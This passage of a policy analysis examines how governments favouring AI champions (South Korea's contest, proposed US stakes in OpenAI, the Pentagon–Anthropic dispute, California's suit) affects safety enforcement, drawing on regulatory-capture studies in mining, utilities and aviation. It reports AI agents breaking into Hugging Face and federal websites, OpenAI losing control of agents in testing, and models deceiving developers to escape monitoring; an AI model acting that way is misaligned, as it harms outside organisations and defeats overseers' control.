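South Korea set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, before the legislature passed the Act. Article 12 of the Act places the institute under the science ministry and tasks it with analysing risks, developing ways to test for them and cooperating with other countries. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, according to the title page of its guide to the EU's code of practice. The parent institute is a government laboratory that mainly develops technology.

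The institute tests models for risks that the champions' contest largely ignores. When reporters visited in autumn 2026, it was examining recent Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks, and for how they behaved when acting autonomously, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. These tests address concerns about frontier AI much more directly than China's filing test does. They also don't depend on the compute threshold, so the institute can examine a champion's model even if Article 32 does not cover it.

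The ministry therefore has access to better safety information than its rules require. The Act also gives the ministry, not the institute, the power to issue corrective orders and fines. If the institute found that a champion's model gave real help with a cyberattack, it would report this to the same ministry that had supplied the chips and was about to announce the winners. The institute could publish the finding to make it harder to ignore, but its staff would be embarrassing their own ministry.

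### Leverage and the temptation to be lenient

The power to withdraw champion status is a much larger threat than anything in the AI Basic Act. Each remaining team gets chips worth about 40 billion won for six months, more than 1,300 times the Act's maximum fine. The ministry can attach conditions to this support without asking the legislature. The contest also gives it unusually good information. In the first round, ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, probably more than a regulator enforcing Article 32 would see.

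The ministry has also carried out the threat. It removed Naver, one of the country's strongest AI developers, for breaking a condition, and it removed Motif even though its model was the highest-ranked outside the United States and China. A ministry that only wanted impressive results would probably have kept both. If it also required teams to pass a test for dangerous capabilities, they would have good reason to expect it to enforce that requirement.

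The threat of losing the government's chips is weaker against the larger companies. SK Telecom, with annual revenue of around 17 trillion won, could replace them at modest cost, whereas Upstage might have to abandon its largest models. Naver left and carried on with its business. Eliminating a team also doesn't withdraw its model from use, because the contestants publish their weights, as DeepSeek does.

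There are also good reasons to expect the ministry to be lenient. If it announced that a champion's model was dangerous, it would be reporting a failure of its own programme. The government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI, and Ryu presented the second-round results as progress towards that goal. DigitalToday reported that in March 2026 Bae asked the contestants why South Korea could not create a company like Anthropic, and said that investment over the next two to three years would decide whether it succeeded. He also planned for the state to take shares in AI startups through a public investment fund.

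Bae's past at LG adds a more personal conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it affected the results. LG came first in January, with the top scores from both outside specialists and users and on the benchmarks. In August, under the same minister, it fell to third and avoided elimination by 3.2 points.

No one can yet point to a safety violation that the ministry overlooked, because the safety duties apply to none of the champions and the grace period is still running. If the conflict of interest has had an effect, it more likely shaped the rules than their enforcement. The ministry made independence a condition of staying in the contest and made safety worth a few points. An independent regulator would probably have objected, which is one reason governments tried to separate promotion from regulation in nuclear power.

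The arrangement will be tested more if the champions grow. The ministry is considering a separate programme to support frontier models. With 10,000 B200 chips, a team could pass $10^{26}$ operations in six months, so the ministry's decision to supply the chips would largely determine when a champion became subject to the safety duties. The ministry would then have to supervise a training run it was paying for. But it would know about the run from the start, whereas the Act otherwise leaves developers to decide for themselves whether they are covered.

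The third round offers an earlier opportunity. In August the ministry had not yet decided how to score it and planned to consult the three remaining teams. The specialists quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) wanted more varied benchmarks, clearer measures of usability and help for eliminated teams. One said that a Korean model should meet the country's security needs, but nobody proposed making a test for dangerous capabilities a condition of winning. The AI Safety Institute could probably run one, at little cost compared with 120 billion won of chips. But with three teams competing for two places, the ministry could fail only one of them without giving up its plan for two champions.

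## The United States: proposed state shareholdings in AI companies

The United States has no list of AI champions and holds no competition to choose them. It favours its leading developers through contracts, help with infrastructure and political support, and in 2026 President Trump began to talk about the government owning part of them.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for companies of this size. Infrastructure support is probably worth more, because these companies can raise money more easily than they can find sites and electricity. The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump appeared with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to announce Stargate, a privately financed plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Six months later he told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres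 and open federal land to them. Any big developer can use most of this help, so it favours the industry more than a single champion.

### The offer of 5%

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters, speaking of AI companies, that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which might pay a dividend to households. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on economics.

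On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government a 5% stake. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), Altman wanted the other leading developers to do the same. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that a source had told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had never discussed a shareholding, and that both sides denied any such talks.

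Trump was still undecided in the autumn about taking shares in the leading AI companies. In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising them but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither the White House nor the companies appear to have announced a deal since, and the plan may need an act of Congress.

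The government already holds about 10% of Intel, and in May 2026 it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be about as large as the combined stake of Chinese state investors in DeepSeek.

### What the public would get

Trump's main argument, which he made in June, is that people will like AI better if they share in its profits (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). The argument has some merit, since a few companies may capture a large part of the gains from AI while many other people lose work to it. But a 5% stake in one company would give each household little. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round in March. Divided among roughly 134 million American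 households, that is a one-time payment of about $320 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each household would get about $13 a year. A tax on the profits of all AI companies could raise more without making the government an owner.

The other argument for a stake is that it would give the government a say in the firm's decisions. Whether it would depends on the terms, and the American precedents are discouraging. The government got no board seat or special right to information with its Intel shares, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It has more power at U.S. Steel, where it holds a golden share that lets it veto some business decisions, including plant closures. A similar share in OpenAI could carry a veto over releasing a model. But the government designed the U.S. Steel veto to keep production going, while a safety regulator sometimes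 needs to stop it.

California and Delaware influenced OpenAI's safety arrangements without owning any shares. In October 2025 their attorneys general had to decide whether to oppose OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They let the plan go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could stop a model's release. The federal government could ask for similar conditions in return for a contract or a permit.

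### Conflict of interest and rescue

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the offer raises concerns about regulatory conflicts, the same objection that Huddleston and DeHaven make to state ownership in general. The conflict would be milder than at General Motors in one respect, because the government would have no purchase price to recover on donated shares. But a company that gives away $42.6 billion probably expects something in return, even if only goodwill. OpenAI first raised the idea long before its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so it can't have been seeking leniency for that incident.

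Critics also worry that a partly state-owned company would become too big to fail. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing behind its data centres, then withdrew the suggestion within hours. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one of the leading companies failed, others would take its place. Such competition is a good argument against a rescue, and it would also make it easier for a regulator to suspend one company's model.

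A shareholding would make Sacks's promise less believable. Lenders might assume that the government would not let its own investment fail and charge the company less interest, which would encourage it to borrow more. With more debt, the company would be more likely to go bankrupt during a long suspension, so officials would be more reluctant to order one. This could happen even if no official cared about the value of the shares.

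### What a safety order would cost the shareholder

Suppose that the government owns 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation. A federal agency then orders the company to withdraw its best model until it passes a safety test, and the company's value falls by a fifth. The government loses:

$$0.05 \times 0.20 \times \$852\text{ billion} \approx \$8.5\text{ billion}$$

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so a loss of $8.5 billion would equal 14 hours of revenue. The loss would also be only on paper unless the government sold the shares. At Anthropic, which Deutscher valued at $965 billion in July, the equivalent loss would be about $9.7 billion. Only something like Sanders's plan would involve a large sum. A half stake in OpenAI would lose $85 billion in value, or six days of federal revenue.

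Taxation already gives the government a larger interest in these companies than a 5% stake would. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%, so for every $79 of profit left for shareholders, the Treasury in principle collects $21. If OpenAI's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect after tax, an order that reduces it by $170 billion also reduces future tax by about $45 billion. On this rough estimate, a 5% stake would increase the government's existing interest in OpenAI by only about a fifth. Deductions and foreign earnings would make the true amount of lost tax smaller, and the Treasury would recover some of it from competitors that won OpenAI's customers.

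Under Altman's version, every leading developer would give the government 5% of its shares. An order against OpenAI alone would then cost the government less, because its shares in rivals would rise as customers moved to them, but a strict rule for the whole industry would cost it more. If such a rule cut the value of both OpenAI and Anthropic by a fifth, the government would lose about $18 billion, slightly more than a day's federal revenue. Spreading the shareholdings would therefore make the government fairer between companies but somewhat more reluctant to regulate the whole industry.

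The political damage is harder to calculate and probably larger. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. A president who boasts about a gain on shares will not want to announce a loss, whatever its size relative to the budget. If households were receiving a dividend, a fall of a fifth would cost each of them less than $3 a year, but opponents could still accuse the president of cutting everyone's dividend. The other shareholders would lose about $162 billion, and they would complain whether or not the government owned shares.

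Trump has been reluctant to regulate AI developers even though the government holds no shares in them. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. On 2 June he signed a version under which developers are asked for a month of early access to their models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Competition with China was enough to soften the order. A shareholding would add to Trump's reluctance, but $8.5 billion seems minor compared with that competition.

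### What federal authorities can require

No federal law in force in early December 2026 requires an AI developer to test a frontier model before release or to report a safety incident. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Linklaters, 2026).

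The June 2026 order replaced it with the voluntary 30-day review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order expressly avoids creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the order still sets up substantial procedures, including classified tests run by the NSA. A later president or Congress could make these procedures compulsory fairly quickly.

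The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's models, also has agreements with major American developers. It tests their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). China's filing test does not cover these dangerous capabilities, so American officials may know more about them than Chinese officials do. But because the agreements are voluntary, a developer could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

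| Measure | What it involves | Binding on the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days of government access before wider release | No |
| Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks | No |
| Export controls | Limits on supplying a model to foreigners | Yes, when the Commerce Department imposes them |
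| California's frontier AI law | Published safety framework and incident reports | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier AI law | Published safety framework and incident reports | Yes, from January 2027 |

The federal review is also secret. The administration did not publish the framework behind it. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Fortune (2026) relayed a report that submitted models stay in high-security environments during the review and that the company's employees have limited access to them. If so, the review restricts internal use of a new model for up to a month, whereas China's rules do not restrict internal use. But a developer can avoid the restriction by not submitting the model.

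Trump argues that no new law is needed because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, as he wrote in a post quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He is partly right. Hacking is a crime, and regulators can punish a company for deceiving its customers. The export controls of June 2026 cut off all users' access to two Anthropic models, a more severe measure than any government in Europe or South Korea has taken against a frontier model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls around the end of June.

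But the export controls came without a published safety standard. Developers had no test they could pass beforehand to protect themselves from such an order, and no list of repairs that would end one. Most of the other powers apply after harm has occurred. Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Trump was still describing penalties as a possibility. When TIME asked him about reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into federal websites, he said that companies whose agents did this "could have penalties" that they would not find acceptable, but added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

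The government restricted Anthropic's models over a suspected weakness in their safeguards, but only warned OpenAI after an actual attack. This could be favouritism, since OpenAI had offered shares and Anthropic had not, but a simpler explanation is that the government had an easy tool for restricting a product on sale and no obvious one for dealing with an accident in a laboratory. Anthropic's models also entered outside organisations' systems during tests, and no federal penalty seems to have followed for that either.

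### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government has used its power as a customer most forcefully to remove a developer's limits on its model. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private companies' production.

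Anthropic refused, and at the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the government normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was likely punishing the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

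The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments are accountable for how they use force, and that a private supplier able to veto lawful military operations would hold a power nobody had voted to give it. Anthropic replied that its models were not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with data the government can already buy. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Instead, it applied the label, which threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the military. That business was worth far more than the contract of up to $200 million.

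This is the reverse of the usual worry about champions. The government used a damaging sanction against a leading company to oppose limits that the company described as safety measures. A safety regulator could use the same method, for example by making dangerous-capability tests a condition of federal contracts. But the government can use this kind of leverage for whatever it wants at the time. If it had owned 5% of Anthropic in February, it could also have pressed the same demand as a shareholder. If the government gains a voice inside AI companies, officials may use it to ask for fewer restrictions.

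### State safety laws and California's suit

The binding safety rules in the United States come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as South Korea's. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's law will set a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

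California's fines are small, at up to $1 million per violation, and its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report a break-in by AI agents that hurts nobody.

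On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and over similar incidents. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not the frontier AI law. Public nuisance law traditionally covers harms to a whole community, such as pollution and blocked roads.

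The general laws probably suit the case better. They let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas the frontier AI law allows only fines. They may also lead to larger penalties. The unfair competition law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, and California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safeguards, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to award that much, but the threat is still much greater than that of a $1 million fine.

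Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This is a weak defence, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee, though the complaint about consistency may be fair. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

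California's main weakness is its lack of information. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is even partly right, a state with the legal power to demand documents was struggling to learn what had happened. Federal agencies that get early access to models have no duty to share what they find. The suit may help, since a court can order a company to hand over evidence.

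California sued even though it also had money at risk. The state's budget relies heavily on income tax from people with large stock market gains, and many of OpenAI's shareholders and employees live there. Relative to its revenue, California probably has more to lose from a fall in OpenAI's value than the federal government would with a 5% stake. It may have sued partly because Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so the official who brings the case does not have to balance the budget.

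Florida has also acted. Its Republican attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June, claiming that they had hidden ChatGPT's risks from users (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026), so Democrats are not the only ones pursuing state enforcement. On 12 November, advocacy groups went further and asked a court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

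### Proposals to override state law

The Trump administration and many AI companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The Justice Department has also joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

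Two proposals in 2026 combined pre-emption of state laws with federal safety duties. One, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. California would gain little, because the law it would give up is, as written, much like the federal one.

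The second proposal, a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating, is stronger. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the bill would also override state AI laws and that the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state law if the federal standard is too weak. In October she published her own principles, which include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

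There is a serious case for a single national rule. California has no equivalent of the NSA's classified tests, and a federal power to block a release would be far stronger than any state's power to fine a company afterwards. Developers would also not have to comply with dozens of different laws. If the federal government tested models rigorously and used the power to block them, the public would probably be safer than under state laws alone.

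The federal government might not use this power. In September Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could "self-police". Self-policing would be looser than American aviation regulation, in which the regulator delegates much of an aircraft's certification to the manufacturer's staff but can still refuse it. If federal law pre-empted state AI laws, a reluctant administration could leave a dangerous model on the market, and no state AI law could prevent this. The risk would be greater if the same administration had accepted shares in the developer. At present, California's attorney general can enforce the state's AI laws even if the federal government has a conflict of interest.

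Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a comprehensive one. The bills' effect on California's suit would depend on their wording. Nuisance and unfair competition laws apply to every kind of business, so a bill that overrode only state rules written for AI development might not affect the suit. A bill that barred states from using any law to control how companies develop models could end it.

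## Safety enforcement against favoured firms in mining, utilities and aviation

Research on regulatory capture in AI has mostly examined how companies try to influence governments, not whether the public ends up less safe. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 13 interviews, experts named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, among the main channels of influence. In ten, they described companies working through academics. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They said much less about enforcement, probably because no American, British or EU agency was yet enforcing rules on such systems.

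One interviewee described an older failure, in which Facebook let advertisers target housing adverts by race. The interviewee said technology companies sometimes broke established rules for ten years because officials did not understand what was happening and could not extend the rules to new systems. Officials had not chosen to be lenient, but each year without enforcement made the lack of it seem more normal.

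*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The national interest is also the usual argument for having a national champion, so a champion can probably invoke it more easily than other companies can. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

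In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses economic theory to argue that technology rules are especially prone to capture. A few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses only a little and so has little reason to organise. He would rather courts applied general laws on harm and fraud, as California is asking a court to do with OpenAI. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt.

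None of this work counts accidents, injuries or violations. Researchers have counted them in older industries, where they can compare favoured firms with others.

### Worker deaths at politically connected companies

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers 276 listed Chinese companies in mining, oil, metals, chemicals and construction. It counts 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013, using company reports, government records and newspapers. It treats a company as connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or deputy mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least equal rank. Favour in this study therefore means a manager's personal tie to government, not a title given to the company or a state shareholding.

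Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. Part of the gap arose because connected companies differed in size and industry. After adjusting for these, and for province, profits and state ownership, Fisman and Wang still found a gap of about 0.05, or one extra death every two years at a company with 10,000 workers. That makes the death rate at connected companies two to three times the rate at other companies.

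The gap was about the same within a single company, between years with and without a connected manager. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it makes it unlikely that connected companies were simply in more dangerous businesses. Connected companies were also more profitable, so generally bad management is not a convincing explanation either.

Inspection records suggest that connections kept inspectors away until somebody died but gave no protection afterwards. Among companies whose connections changed during the period, newspapers reported a major safety violation in 4.6% of the years without a death when a company had no connected manager, and in none when it had one. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain this difference. In years with a death, the rate was about 16% with or without a connected manager. Investors seem to have expected connections to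 give no protection after a death, because connected companies' shares lost about 8 percentage points more than other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident.

China's safety enforcement failed because officials were unwilling to enforce the law. The country had safety laws and, from 2001, a separate work safety agency, but the local boards that enforced the laws answered to officials whose careers depended on growth. From 2005, provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials whose areas missed their safety targets. In provinces that adopted these rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies, compared with 30% at other companies. Deaths were already falling across the country, and provinces chose when to adopt the rules, so the rules did not cause the whole decline. But the much larger fall at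 connected companies is good evidence that officials had been able to protect those workers before the rules changed.

The rules may have had a side effect. After they came in, connected companies were fined less often for pollution than unconnected ones, a gap that had barely existed before. Fisman and Wang suggest that companies switched from using their connections to avoid safety rules to using them to avoid environmental rules. Their evidence for this weakens when they compare each company only with itself over time.

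The study has other limits. Companies choose their managers, so some may have hired a former mayor because they expected trouble. Some deaths go unreported, which may be why the gap was smallest in coal mining, where mines are remote and owners have pressed families to keep quiet. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since an earlier draft by Fisman and Wang (2013) put the death rate at connected companies at five times the rate at other companies. Some researchers expect the opposite effect, because former politicians may care more about workers than businesspeople do.

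The finding about timing is probably the one that applies best to AI. The Wuhan authorities stopped Baidu's taxis after the cars had blocked the ring roads, just as inspectors went to connected companies after a death. If favour mainly reduces checks before an accident, a champion's record of punishment after accidents is weak evidence of how closely anyone is monitoring it.

Tying officials' promotions to safety results would work less well for AI, because the rule needs a measure that is fairly hard to dispute, such as the number of deaths. AI incident counts are easier to dispute, and an official whose career depended on a low count would have a reason not to record incidents.

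Nobody could currently repeat the study for AI developers. Suppose five ordinary developers each have a serious incident once every ten years, and five champions have them twice as often. After ten years, the champions would have had about ten incidents and the others about five. If favour made no difference, chance would still give the champions at least ten of those 15 incidents about 15% of the time. Fisman and Wang could detect a doubling only because they had data on hundreds of companies and more than a thousand deaths.

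### Public and private utilities in the United States

State ownership gives officials a different reason for leniency. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same job under the same laws. It covers 4,111 power stations and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 of the larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

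They expected public facilities to break the rules more often, because public managers need political support to spend money on compliance. They also expected regulators to punish public facilities less. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the public the regulator serves, and the regulator can't realistically threaten to close a city's only waterworks.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
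|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious violation of air rules in a year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | Almost no difference | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

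The evidence that public facilities commit more violations is stronger than the evidence that regulators are lenient with them, but the gap in violations is small. About 11% of the power stations and hospitals broke the air rules in a given year, so a 9% higher rate at public facilities is a difference of one percentage point. The gap was not statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility. On leniency, only the result for air pollution fines is clear. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts because their data cover nearly every utility of that size, but chance also affects which violations a regulator pursues in a particular year.

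Other research is mixed. A 2008 study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results agree with theirs. Earnhart and Jacobson studied 2,515 facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act between 1997 and 2016. According to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator had taken action against them, while private ones showed no clear response. City sewage plants also faced enforcement more often than private facilities. They had more discharge violations too, so this doesn't show that regulators were stricter for the same offence, but it is hard to reconcile with a general habit of sparing public bodies. Other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power stations,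 did get less attention than private ones.

Where regulators were lenient, they had the violation records and the authority to act but lacked a sanction they could realistically use. Local governments own most of the public facilities in the sample, while federal and state agencies enforce the laws. Any leniency therefore occurred even though owner and enforcer were separate, much as the French government and the EU are in the case of Mistral.

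These results have little bearing on small state shareholdings in AI companies, because a city waterworks has no private shareholders or competitors, while a company like OpenAI has both. The studies are more relevant to an AI system that a government runs itself, or to a single supplier whose model a health service needs every day.

### China's central state companies

Some Chinese state companies are powerful enough to defy the officials who regulate them. In *Central Protectionism in China*, Eaton and Kostka (2017) collected records of 2,370 environmental violations from 2004 to 2016 by companies that the central government owns. Four electricity generators and two oil companies accounted for 62% of them. Eaton and Kostka call these companies national champions because the government has tried since the late 1980s to build them into global competitors.

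Low rank was one obstacle for China's environmental regulators. The heads of central state companies also hold positions in the state hierarchy, and Eaton and Kostka report that in 2010 the heads of 54 of the roughly 120 companies ranked as ministers. The environment agency became a full ministry only in 2008, and the local bureaus that carried out most inspections ranked far lower. A Chinese scholar of regulation compared the regulators to a cat chasing a mouse when "the mouse is bigger than the cat". The body that supervises state companies also judged their managers mainly on profit and growth, and the environment ministry had no part in those evaluations.

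Officials in one industrial district of Shanxi province wanted two state power companies to save energy. They asked for help from the city, then the province, and finally the parent company's headquarters in Beijing, without success. They also feared that the companies would cut the district's electricity if they pushed too hard.

Regulators sometimes won. In June 2013 the environmental bureau in the city of Anqing fined a subsidiary of the oil company Sinopec 90,000 yuan (about $15,000) for air pollution. The amount was trivial for Sinopec, but local bureaus hardly ever fined such companies. The bureau's new director was a former deputy mayor and had support from the ministry in Beijing. Later that year, officials elsewhere persuaded a court to freeze 22 bank accounts of a PetroChina oil field that had refused to pay for years of leaks, and the company returned to negotiations. In August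 2013 the ministry stopped approving new projects by Sinopec and PetroChina after they missed pollution targets. Withholding permits, which the central government also did to robotaxi companies in 2026, works without anyone having to collect a fine.

Eaton and Kostka acknowledge that, without a comparison group, they cannot show that central state companies break the rules more often than private ones. The six worst offenders run so many power stations and refineries that even an ordinary rate of violations would produce a long list. Eaton and Kostka also cite a study that gives some support to the opposite view, that managers of state companies comply more because they hope for political careers. Their evidence on how enforcement failed is stronger, and comes partly from more than 190 interviews with officials, managers and others.

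Local regulators knew about many of the violations, since most of the database comes from their reports. But they lacked authority over companies that outranked them, and their sanctions were too weak to matter to those companies. A later amendment, in force since January 2015, toughened the law by removing the cap on pollution fines and allowing regulators to charge them by the day.

Later research supports moving enforcement to a higher level of government. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* finds that pollution fell when China took environmental enforcement away from local governments, mainly because local leaders could no longer protect polluters rather than because inspectors had more resources. A similar change in AI would help with the lenient city governments that Cheng and Lim describe, but would do less about a company protected by officials in Beijing.

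Most of China's AI champions are private companies whose founders hold no comparable rank, and Beijing's treatment of Alibaba and TAL shows how exposed they are to government action. China Mobile is a closer match because it is a central state company. If it became a main supplier of AI to local governments, officials who found a fault in its models could be in much the same position as those in Shanxi.

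### Boeing and delegated certification

Boeing is a national champion because of its government contracts and political backing. It is the only American manufacturer of large airliners, a major military supplier and one of the country's biggest exporters, and presidents of both parties have promoted its sales abroad. The US government has not formally named it a champion, and owned no shares in it while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation safety regulator, was certifying the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

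The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. A manufacturer submits plans for showing that each system meets the rules, and the FAA either reviews each plan itself or delegates the review to employees of the manufacturer who are authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. These employees used to report to the FAA, but from 2009 Boeing managed its own in a unit of about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised the unit had about 45 staff.

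Many aviation companies have such arrangements, so delegation was not a special favour to Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and eventually 79 of 91. Congress also pressed the FAA to delegate more, in a law that the industry had lobbied for and that was signed three weeks before the first crash.

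### What the FAA did not learn

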